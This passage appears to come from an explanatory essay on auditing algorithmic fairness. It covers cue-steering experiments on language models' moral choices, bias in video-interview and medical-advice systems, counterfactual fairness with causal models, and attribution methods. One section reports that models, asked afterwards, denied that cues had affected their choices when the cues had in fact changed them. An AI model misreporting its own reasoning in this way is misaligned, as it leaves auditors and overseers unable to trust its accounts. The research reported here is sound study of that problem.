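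Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments. Takemoto's Moral Machine experiment used "Case 1" and "Case 2", so its estimates of how much body size affects models' decisions may partly reflect those labels.

### Steering a decision both ways

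A remark that favors one side may have a different effect from an equally strong remark that favors the other. In the loan example, suppose a friendly note on the file adds half a point to an applicant's score and an unfriendly note takes half a point away. The friendly note changes no decisions, because the scores are whole numbers and nobody was half a point short. With the unfriendly note, 20 of the 200 applicants lose their loans because they had scored exactly 7. A tester who tried only friendly notes would conclude that notes don't affect decisions.

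Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, therefore put each question to a model without a cue, with a cue toward one option and with the same cue toward the other. The effect of a cue is

Δ = (share choosing the favored option with the cue) − (share choosing it without).

In one set of questions, the models had to choose which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old ones. The groups differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. The other sets covered social stereotypes and everyday dilemmas. Most cues were single sentences, such as a user's remark about whom they would prefer to save. The models were GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B.

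On average, a cue shifted the choices by 15.0 points in the life-saving questions, 17.7 in the stereotype questions and 12.3 in the everyday dilemmas. Repeating the questions without a cue shifted the choices by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one age group 47% of the time without a cue. Adding a sentence about whom "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favor changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence favored.

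A model that seems neutral without a cue may still be easier to push one way than the other. This happened in 44% of the life-saving tests where the model had shown no detectable preference. A paired test without cues would have missed these cases.

Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect, which still means that the model's decision depended on them. Among the statistically significant effects, 17.7% went against the cue in the life-saving questions and 10.5% in the questions about stereotypes, but almost none did in the everyday dilemmas. Many of these reversals came from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, for which about three-quarters of the significant effects in the first two sets went against the cue. Other models often objected to discrimination in their written reasoning and then favored the group that the cue had argued against, which suggests why reversals can happen.

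Blandfort and colleagues asked the models afterwards whether there had been any attempt to influence them and, if so, whether it had worked. In 78% of the cases where a cue had backfired, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice. DeepSeek, however, usually said that the cue had pushed it the other way.

Some of the denials may have been correct. If a cue lowers the share of answers that save the young from 50% to 30%, up to 80% of the answers could have been the same without it. But if a model denies the effect nearly every time, its denials don't help an auditor find the answers that changed.

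### Bookshelves, glasses and lighting

Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting, a public broadcaster in Munich, tested video-interview software from the local company Retorio. The software scores applicants on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The journalists changed a white actress's appearance, the brightness of a Black woman's video and the background behind an Asian man, according to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*.

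| Change | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Glasses | Less conscientious |
| Headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| Darker video | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| Art or a bookshelf in the background | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |

Changing the sound had little effect, although the software was supposed to use it too. The actress may have spoken or moved slightly differently each time she changed her appearance, so the results for glasses and the headscarf are less certain. Darkening an existing video avoids this problem. The test covered only a few people and one product, and it measured personality scores, not whether anyone got a job.

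Retorio replied that such factors also count in "a normal job interview". The research on human interviewers only partly supports this. Cook, Thompson and Ross (2023), in *Virtual first impressions*, showed 167 people photographs of faces against six video-call backgrounds. On a seven-point scale, faces scored 4.96 for competence in front of a bookcase and 4.41 in front of a living room. But faces in front of a blank wall scored 4.85, not significantly lower than with the bookcase. A smile made a bigger difference than the choice between a bookcase and a living room.

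The participants in that study saw only a face and a background. People who hear an applicant's answers seem to pay less attention to the room. Scott and Roulin (2024), in *Does Background Type and Blurring Affect Performance Ratings in Video Interviews?*, asked 276 people with hiring experience to rate recorded interviews. The ratings did not depend on whether applicants sat in a home office or a bedroom, or on whether they blurred the background.

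Signs of an applicant's identity can still affect evaluations. In an experiment with 222 Germans, *How different backgrounds in video interviews can bias evaluations of applicants* (Basch, Roulin and colleagues, 2024) found that visible signs of Islam made an applicant seem less competent but did not change ratings of the interview itself. Such signs may be uncommon in practice. In 626 mock interviews and 523 real ones for competitive education programs, *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews* (Roulin, Koutsoumpis and colleagues, 2026) found that backgrounds revealing a personal or protected status were very rare and had no connection with the ratings.

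Retorio's reply would be a poor defense even if every interviewer cared about bookshelves, because the software would then be copying a human habit that may be a bad way to choose staff. Creel and Hellman's worry about arbitrary rules applied at scale would also apply if many companies used the software.

### Tone in medical messages

Patients describe their symptoms in different ways, and some make typing errors or sound anxious. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether realistic changes of this kind, with no clinical content, affect the treatment that language models recommend. According to MIT News, these changes do affect it. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models change their recommendations more than clinicians do when only the patient's gender or style of language changes.

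*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later made a larger comparison with doctors. The researchers excluded medical cases in which gender might matter medically, then used GPT-4o to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the message more emotional or more hesitant. Five models and ten physicians decided whether the patient should manage at home, see someone in person, or have a test or referral. The majority view of three physicians on the original case served as the correct answer.

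On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with this standard 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. When the message was more emotional, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the changes in wording often made this worse. A model that is accurate on tidy text may therefore still be influenced by how a patient writes.

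Rewriting a message can accidentally change its medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but that comparison favors them because the researchers had selected the cases for the physicians' consistency. The models' losses are more informative, since they occurred in cases where the physicians' majority decision had not changed.

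### When surroundings are evidence

Physicians' decisions are a practical but imperfect test of relevance. A frightened message may be a sign of severe pain, and a physician can become more worried without changing a yes-or-no decision. Physicians can also share a prejudice. If they and a model both took women's pain less seriously than men's, their agreement would not make gender relevant.

Whether context counts as evidence also depends on the question. Shaw and colleagues wrote their stories in the second person and asked, "Which of the following would you do?" In its written reasoning, Qwen sometimes treated an unpleasant story about a roommate as a clue to the user's mood, and so to how the user was likely to behave. That is sensible when predicting behaviour, because people in a bad mood may well be less helpful, but the roommate is irrelevant to advice about what someone ought to do.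 Some of the shift may therefore come from a model answering a different question than the researchers intended.

Blandfort and colleagues sometimes first gave models three examples in which someone had saved the smaller group. These examples had more than three times as much influence when the models were allowed to reason, and in their written reasoning the models often treated them as clues to a hidden rule. People normally give a model examples to show it what they want, so it is usually right to learn from them. But a model shouldn't favour, say, right-handed people when deciding whose life to save just because the examples did. Similarly, a user's stated preference matters when they ask for help choosing a holiday, but not when they ask which stranger should live.

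A bookshelf might be weak evidence of conscientiousness if tidy, well-read people owned more of them. A company that relied on this evidence would need to show that it predicted good work and provided information that the applicant's answers didn't. It would also be easy to fake, since anyone can add a virtual bookshelf to a video call.

### Do the results apply to larger models?

For three of the four model families in their main test, Shaw and colleagues used models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems. The much weaker effects in GPT-4.1 suggest that those systems would not show the same fall of about 30 points. But size alone may not be the reason, because when Shaw and colleagues compared sizes within the same family, the larger model was sometimes more sensitive.

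Elkins and Chun found a similar but uneven pattern. The five models most sensitive to framing were the four small open models they tested and Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model. Claude Haiku 4.5's endorsement rates differed by 71 points between the most and least favorable statements, compared with 18 for GPT-5.1. For Grok 4.1, the difference was 47 points without reasoning and 20 with it.

Larger models responded strongly to the cues in Blandfort and colleagues' experiment. But those cues named the group to favor, whereas Shaw and colleagues' stories had nothing to do with the dilemma. A model could learn to ignore a story about a train station and still give too much weight to a remark about whom to save. Developers have released newer models since these experiments, but if those models handle one kind of irrelevant context better, that would be weak evidence that they handle the other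 better too.

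## Counterfactual fairness and its causal model

A paired test misses any influence that reaches the decision through the inputs it holds fixed. In the loan example, changing the group label changes no decisions, but belonging to group 1 makes someone more likely to live in district 0, where loans are harder to get. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a criterion that counts this influence. A decision about a person is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly.

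Nobody can observe this other version of the person. To calculate what would have happened to them, an investigator needs a precise theory of how group membership affects people's lives.

### How a structural causal model works

A *structural causal model* has one equation for each measured variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its causes. These causes can be other measured variables or *background variables*, which are unmeasured factors that nothing in the model influences. People usually draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects and no loops.

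Unlike ordinary statistical equations, the model's equations also predict what would happen if someone changed a variable. A barometer reading predicts storms well, but moving the needle does not change the weather. To represent such an *intervention*, the investigator replaces the variable's equation with a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on the variable, leaving its causes unchanged.

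The loan example needs one more ingredient, because knowing that 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live in district 1 does not explain why. Suppose each applicant has a background variable *U*, which stands for everything besides group that affects where they live, such as jobs and family ties. *U* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Applicants in group 0 live in district 1 if *U* is below 0.8, and applicants in group 1 live there if *U* is below 0.2. A separate background variable determines the payment record *R*. Group therefore affects the decision by a single route:

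*A* → *Z* → decision.

### The definition and its three steps

Let *D*(*a*) be the decision a person would get if an intervention set their group to *a* and left their background variables alone. A rule is counterfactually fair if

P(*D*(*a*) = *d* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*D*(*a′*) = *d* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every decision *d*, every other group *a′*, and every combination of group *a* and other features *x*. Both sides describe the same person, who actually belongs to group *a* and has features *x*. The left side gives their chances in their own group and the right side gives their chances in another. The formula uses probabilities because a person's features may not reveal their background variables exactly.

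Suppose the lender refuses a loan to an applicant from group 1 who lives in district 0 and has a payment record of 5. The right side of the formula takes three steps to calculate.

1. Infer the background variables. People in group 1 live in district 0 only if *U* is at least 0.2, so this applicant's *U* lies between 0.2 and 1.
2. Change the group from 1 to 0, leaving *U* as it is.
3. Recompute what follows. In group 0, the applicant lives in district 1 if *U* is below 0.8. That covers 0.6 of the remaining range of 0.8, or 75%. A payment record of 5 is enough for a loan there.

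The applicant had no chance of approval in group 1 but would have had a 75% chance in group 0, so the rule is not counterfactually fair.

Changing the group moves the 60% of applicants whose *U* lies between 0.2 and 0.8 to the other district. Moving changes the decision only for those with payment records of 5 or 6, who make up a fifth of each district. Changing the group therefore alters 12% of decisions, and every affected applicant does better in group 0.

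The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only features that group membership does not affect. Approving everyone with a payment record of 6 or more would pass. But a rule can pass and still be arbitrary. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) points out that a coin toss satisfies the criterion. Adding a point for owning a bookshelf would also satisfy it, as long as group has no effect on who owns one.

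### When a fair rule has to use the protected attribute

Kusner and colleagues imagine a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A car insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge members of this group.

In a simple version, a driver's taste for red cars is *X* = *A* + *U*, where *A* is 1 for members of this group and 0 for everyone else, and *U* is aggressiveness. Accidents depend only on *U*. Changing the driver's group changes *X*, so it changes a price based on *X* alone, but not a price based on *X* − *A*, which equals *U*. The insurer therefore has to use race to cancel its effect on *X*.

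This fair rule would fail a paired test. If a tester changes *A* and holds *X* fixed, *X* − *A* changes and so does the price. The paired test and the counterfactual test give different results because they compare different people. In this model, a group member who likes red cars as much as a non-member does must be a less aggressive driver, so the tester unintentionally changes the driver's aggressiveness too. A ban on every direct use of a protected attribute would also ban the correction this rule makes by subtracting *A*.

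### Predicting law students' grades

Kusner and colleagues applied the criterion to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They imagined a school predicting applicants' first-year grades from their earlier grades and entrance test scores. They assumed that race and sex influence all three through social disadvantage, so the school cannot safely use any measured feature unadjusted.

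Kusner and colleagues built two predictors that satisfy the criterion under their assumptions. For the first, they assumed that each student has an unmeasured amount of knowledge, unrelated to race or sex, that helps determine the student's earlier grades, test score and first-year grades. They estimated this knowledge and predicted first-year grades from it alone. For the second, they calculated the earlier grades and test score expected for the student's race and sex, and predicted first-year grades only from how far the student was above or below them.

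| Information used to predict first-year grades | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Earlier grades and test score | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Distance above or below the expected results | 0.918 |

The two fair predictors had errors 5% to 6% larger than the predictor that used every feature. This difference may overstate what a school would lose by using a fair predictor, because the school has less reason to predict first-year grades exactly if those grades are biased.

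Kusner and colleagues then used the knowledge model to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. Predictions based on all the features changed with race, as did those based only on grades and test scores, though less. Neither changed much with sex, because sex had little effect on earlier grades or test scores in the fitted model. If the knowledge model is right, leaving race out is therefore not enough to stop predictions from depending on it. The simulation cannot show that the model is right, because the model produced the simulated students. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers usually assess causal methods this way and should check the causal assumptions separately.

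### Acceptable and unacceptable routes

Some effects of group membership may be harmless. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programs. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) explains that within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If sex influenced applicants' choice of department, changing an applicant's sex would change their chance of admission. Berkeley would then fail the test of counterfactual fairness even if every department treated men and women alike.

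Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, treat the effect through choice of department as fair. Their version of the criterion changes a person's group only along the routes that someone has judged unfair, and keeps the person's actual group along the others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that this is the same as ordinary counterfactual fairness if every route is unfair. *SPARC* (2024) proposes a more recent method of this kind and gives a medical reason for the distinction. Some diseases occur mainly in one sex, so it should be acceptable for a model that predicts them to give men and women different risks.

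Suppose the lender also adds one point for belonging to group 0, so that group affects the decision directly as well as through district. If an auditor removes the point from everyone in group 0 but leaves them in their own districts, 10% of their decisions change. If the auditor keeps the point but moves them to the districts where they would have lived in group 1, 12% change. Doing both changes 22%. An auditor who accepts the effect through district would object only to the 10%, while one who accepts neither effect would object to all 22%.

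Chiappa and Gillam correct features on an unfair route instead of discarding them, because those features may still contain useful information. If an unfair route lowers women's test scores by four points, their method adds the four points back and uses the corrected score. Some earlier methods averaged over the affected features, which lost information specific to each applicant.

Judging every route separately is tedious in a large graph. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, let an auditor label variables instead. A *resolving variable* is one that group membership influences in a way the auditor accepts, as many people would accept choice of department. A skeptical auditor rejects every route from group to decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. A "benevolent" one accepts every route unless it passes through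 a variable labeled as a proxy. A rule is free of *proxy discrimination* if

P(*D* = *d* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*D* = *d* | do(*P* = *p′*))

for every decision *d* and all values *p* and *p′* of the proxy *P*, where "do" means that an intervention sets the proxy to that value.

In the original loan example, the lender approves 50% of applicants if an intervention moves everyone to district 1, and 30% if it moves everyone to district 0. The rule therefore discriminates by proxy if the auditor has labeled district a proxy. This calculation resembles a paired test, but an intervention also changes whatever the proxy causes. If living in district 0 lowered people's payment records by a point, the lender would have to both remove the two-point bonus for district 1 and add the lost point back to pass.

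An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to imagine changing a person's race, only their address or name. Other writers define proxy discrimination differently. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on correlation, causes or intentions, and concludes that none is clearly right.

### Where moral judgment enters the graph

Kusner and colleagues disagree with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann about whether sex's influence on choice of department excuses a gap in admissions. Whether sex has that influence is a factual question, but more admissions data would not settle whether it excuses the gap. Kusner and colleagues excuse the gap if the choice is under the applicant's control, because they think free will then outweighs the cultural background to the choice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see that background as the problem. They think part of what makes sex discrimination wrong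 is that society treats mathematics as a male subject, so a method that sets this pattern aside misses much of what people object to.

Someone also has to decide which attributes deserve protection. Silva stresses that the definition of counterfactual fairness takes this list as given and that no automatic procedure should choose what goes on it.

Even naming a background variable can involve a judgment. In another example, Kusner and colleagues modeled 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. In their model, searches and arrests depend on race and on an unmeasured factor called "criminality", which they assumed to be independent of race. Any prediction based only on this factor is therefore counterfactually fair in the model. But if the factor partly reflected how heavily police patrolled someone's neighborhood, calling it "criminality" would make an unfair prediction look fair. Kusner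 and colleagues say that the model has no solid theoretical basis and is only an illustration.

The judgment is hardest when past or present injustice affects the outcome. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one group, who then default on loans more often. Even a perfect forecast of defaults violates counterfactual fairness, because some of the people who default would have repaid if they had belonged to another group. Hellman's objection to compounding injustice leads to a similar conclusion.

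Silva takes seriously the objection that such a loan may not help the borrower. If customers avoid a business because of its owner's ethnicity, the business is more likely to fail. Silva suggests first using a realistic forecast to screen out extreme cases, then ranking the remaining applicants by a counterfactually fair score. Governments or charities could share the cost of the loans that fail. This proposal is sensible, but a causal model cannot justify it, because it is about who should pay for injustice.

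### The same data can fit different models

The 12% figure in the loan example depends on an assumption that no data could confirm. The table lists four explanations for why 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live in district 1.

| Explanation | People who would change district | Decisions that would change |
|---|---|---|
| Low *U* leads to district 1 in both groups | 60% | 12% |
| Unrelated factors decide where a person would live in each group | 68% | 13.6% |
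| Low *U* leads to district 1 in group 0, high *U* in group 1 | 100% | 20% |
| Group has no effect on district, but family history affects both | 0% | 0% |

All four fit the lender's records equally well. Even an impossible experiment that assigned people to groups at birth could not distinguish among the first three, because nobody could observe where the same person would live in each group. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling structural equations "in general unfalsifiable even if interventional data for all variables is available".

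Kilbertus and colleagues prove a related result about their own criterion, unresolved discrimination. They construct two causal graphs that produce identical data and have the same resolving variable. The most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination in one graph but not in the other, so no statistical criterion can determine in general whether a predictor has it.

One response is to report a range. If group affects district and nothing else affects both, between 12% and 20% of decisions would change, so the lender fails the criterion whichever explanation is right. Kusner and colleagues also mention a method for making a rule approximately fair under several competing models at once.

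Neither response helps if people disagree about whether group affects district at all. In the last row of the table, the lender's rule is counterfactually fair even though it approves 46% of group 0 and 34% of group 1. Kusner and colleagues would probably say that the list of protected attributes is too short. They argue that if a person's race is protected, their mother's race usually should be too. If family history were added to the list, the rule would no longer be counterfactually fair. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, has since stressed that this advice is not part of the definition.

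A model can also go wrong when its data leave people out. Silva discusses an example by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, in which a disability halves the time someone can study. A disabled applicant who still reaches law school is probably exceptional, but a counterfactually fair predictor might treat them as average. Silva replies that such a predictor can still recognize the disabled applicant's achievement. Suppose two applicants both score 70, but the disabled applicant would have scored 80 without the disability and the other would have scored 60 with it. A fair rule could average each person's two possible scores, giving the disabled applicant 75 and the other 65.

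The reply is correct if the model includes the disability's true effect, which is to lower the score by ten points. But disabled people whose scores fell further may never have applied, so a model fitted only to applicants would probably underestimate that effect. Silva agrees that this kind of selection is a serious problem for causal models.

### Does the criterion reduce to equal selection rates?

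Counterfactual fairness would not need a causal model if it required only equal selection rates, known as demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are essentially the same.

Half of their argument is sound under the common assumption that background variables have the same distribution in every group. In that case, if each person would get the same decision in any group, the groups must have the same overall selection rate. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for admissions when there is no *confounding*, meaning that no hidden factor influences both sex and the other variables. An auditor who accepts this assumption can use unequal rates as evidence that a rule fails. The lender's rates of 46% and 34% would be enough, as would Berkeley's 44% and 35%, provided the gaps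 are not due to chance. A rule with unequal rates can pass in the last row of the table because family history is a confounder there.

The other half of the argument is much weaker. Rosenblatt and Witter take any rule with equal selection rates and treat its output as the person's background variable. They then define a new rule that returns this variable. Changing the person's group does not change the variable, so the new rule counts as counterfactually fair. Silva objects that labeling the output a background variable does not make it a cause of anything.

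In the loan example, suppose again that half of each group lives in each district, which makes the selection rates equal. If *U* below 0.5 leads to district 1 in both groups, changing an applicant's group changes nothing. But if *U* below 0.5 leads there in group 0 and *U* above 0.5 leads there in group 1, changing the group moves every applicant to the other district and alters 20% of decisions. Half of the affected applicants do better in group 0 and half in group 1, so the selection rates stay equal. Silva proves the same point for scores that follow a bell curve, where the verdict depends on the correlation, which nobody can observe, between the scores a person would get in each group.

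Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge earlier work showing that equal rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model. Their theorem applies when they can choose the model. This seems to decide the dispute in Silva's favor, because investigators can't test a rule if they can invent causes to suit it.

Their practical argument is stronger. On the law-school data, they tested two simple methods that adjust predictions according to each student's standing within the student's group. These methods had typical errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for their version of the knowledge model. The method based on expected results was more accurate, with an error of 0.908, but its predictions still differed clearly between groups. The simple methods also preserved the order of students within each group, while the causal methods changed it considerably.

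A school that only wants equal average predictions therefore has little reason to build a causal model. A model is more useful when an auditor wants to accept some causal paths and reject others, since path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness, as Silva notes, have no simple connection to equal rates.

### Can a person's race change while the person stays the same?

A deeper objection is that it may not be meaningful to imagine changing someone's race. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that researchers and courts are wrong to look for discrimination by measuring the effect of race on otherwise identical people. In her view, calling something discrimination both describes and judges it, so detecting it requires an account of the social practices that make up a racial category and a moral theory of how people in that category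 should be treated.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann direct the objection at *modularity*, the assumption that an investigator can change one mechanism in a causal model and leave the others as they were. They ask what it would mean to measure the effect of being Catholic while removing belief in the resurrection, Sunday Mass and the authority of the pope. These are part of what Catholicism is, so they do not seem to be effects of it. They argue that expectations about careers and subjects are likewise part of what it means to belong to a sex in our society.

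They support this with a hypothetical admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The officer is irrational and perhaps unkind, but this seems different from rejecting women. It would be more similar if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and toward certain careers. A causal model therefore leaves out what makes sex discrimination distinctive if it treats sex as only a physical trait and these social patterns as separate effects of it.

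Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would allow the calculation. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is no race to change. If race is a product of history and power, it is hard to see how one person's race could be changed. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may work only if race is a biological trait, a view they consider scientifically outdated.

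They also raise the problem of what to hold fixed. Anyone asking whether a Latina woman would have got a mortgage if she were not Latina has to decide whether she would still have the same parents, neighborhood and income. Kasirzadeh and Smart want developers to publish such choices, along with what they take race to be and whom they consulted about it.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. They also note that experimenters can change how an employer perceives an applicant's race by changing the name on a résumé. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), most causal research now defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people also disagree about what the perception of race is.

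Perceived race works reasonably well for résumé experiments, but it does not help with the loan example, where the lender never learns an applicant's group.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) offers a better reply. It describes a bird trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, "because it is red" and "because it is crimson" are both correct explanations. Redness is still a cause, even though changing the object from red to blue necessarily changes its shade. Color and shade just belong in separate models, one more detailed than the other. Race could similarly be a broad description of many details, such as ancestry, appearance and social position. Changing someone's race would then mean changing enough of these details.

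This answers the claim that race cannot be a cause, but investigators still have to choose which details make up race and which changes to compare. Mossé and colleagues accept that these choices are partly moral and can change the verdict. In a segregated city, for example, living in district 0 might be part of what it means to belong to group 1. The lender's bonus would then penalize the group directly, whereas in the original model the effect is indirect.

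The objection therefore does the most damage to precise claims about individuals, such as the claim that one refused applicant would have had a 75% chance of a loan in the other group. The lender's rule is still open to criticism, because changing only the applicant's address is enough to show that the rule relies on district.

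## Attribution methods

Someone has to suspect that a decision relies on an applicant's address before they can test for it. *Attribution* methods divide the credit for one model output among all the input features, so they might reveal a feature that nobody thought to test. The result is a list of numbers for a form with a few entries, and usually a heatmap for an image, brightest over the pixels that got the most credit.

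Three of the best-known methods are LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. They can give different answers about the same decision.

### LIME

A complicated model may behave simply near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?* to build LIME, which works in four steps.

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text or graying out patches of an image.
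2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features.

The weights in the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* with the smallest value of

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*),

where *f* is the original model, the sum runs over the altered copies *z*, π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for using too many features.

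In the loan example, the lender refuses an applicant with a payment record of 5 in district 0. Suppose the copies are the applicant unchanged, with one point more on the payment record, with one point less, and with the other district. Only the change of district leads to approval, so the simple model gives district a weight of 1 and the payment record a weight of 0. If the copies in district 0 instead cover every payment record from 0 to 9, and all copies count equally, the weight of district falls to about 0.64 and each point of payment record gets about 0.13. Both sets of weights are correct for their own neighborhoods, and whoever runs LIME has to choose how wide to make the neighborhood.

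An explanation for one applicant may also be wrong for the next. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) compares LIME to a straight line that touches a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought together several ways of applying them to models under the name SHAP.

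The calculation starts from the model's average output and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for how much the expected output changes when it is revealed. Because this can depend on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *n* is the number of features, *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

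For the lender's score, *R* + 2*Z*, the order makes no difference. The average payment record is 4.5 and half of all applicants live in district 1, so the average score is 4.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 5.5. The refused applicant scores 5. The two features get

- payment record: 5 − 4.5 = +0.5
- district: 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1

which add up to the gap of −0.5 between the applicant's score and the average.

The order does matter for the yes-or-no decision. The lender approves 40% of all applicants. Among those with a payment record of 5, it approves the half who live in district 1. Revealing the payment record first therefore raises the chance of approval from 40% to 50%, and revealing the district then lowers it to zero. In the other order, the chance falls from 40% to 30% and then to zero.

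| Change in chance of approval, in points | Payment record first | District first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| District | −50 | −10 | −30 |

The payment record counts in the applicant's favor in the score but against the applicant in the decision. A record of 5 is above average but not good enough for someone in district 0. The lender could truthfully report either result.

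### What the loan attribution leaves out

Both calculations identify district as the main reason for the refusal, which is far more than the applicant could learn from a rejection letter. But neither covers the applicant's group, because group is not an input. They also don't show whether district should count, since the numbers would be the same if people in district 0 really did default more often.

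This second gap is central to Babic and colleagues' argument that explaining a decision does not justify it. They imagine an algorithm that allocates donated organs using sensible, publicly known factors, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Everyone can understand the algorithm, and understanding it makes people trust it less. Babic and colleagues conclude that a reliable model can deserve trust without an explanation if there are good moral reasons for how it distributes benefits and harms. But their example also shows why explanations are useful. Without one, nobody would know about the sports car, and the overall pattern of who gets an organ might look fair.

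An auditor could try to fill the first gap by adding group to the list of features. The result depends on how the software calculates *v*(*S*). Lundberg and Lee's definition accounts for connections between the known and unknown features, but SHAP software usually ignores these connections, as *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) points out. Suppose the refused applicant belongs to group 1. The usual version gives group no credit, because the formula does not use it. Under the original definition, the payment record still gets +0.5, but district gets −0.7 and group gets −0.3, because group predicts district.

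The original definition therefore detects the correlation that makes district a proxy, but it also credits a feature the rule does not rely on. It would also explain two identical applications differently. An applicant from group 0 with the same payment record and district would get −1.3 for district and +0.3 for group. The usual version is better for finding out what a rule relies on.

### Integrated gradients

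A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, far too many to try in every order. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed a method that needs less computation and is based on *gradients*. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly.

The gradient at the input itself can be misleading. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 however large the feature gets. If the feature's value is 2, a slight change has no effect, so the gradient is zero. But the output would be 0 without the feature. *Integrated gradients* avoids this by following a straight line from a *baseline*, such as a completely black image, to the actual input and adding up the gradients on the way:

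IG(*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα.

Here *F* is the model, *x* is the input, *x′* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature its full credit of 1. A computer can approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

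The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. For the refused loan applicant's score, a baseline of *R* = 0 and *Z* = 0 gives the payment record +5 and district nothing. District would also get nothing for everyone else in district 0, the people harmed by the model's use of district. With *Z* = 1 in the baseline, district gets −2. A baseline of the average applicant gives the payment record +0.5 and district −1, the same as their Shapley values. Similarly, a black baseline image gives black pixels no credit, even if the model relies on a black mark.

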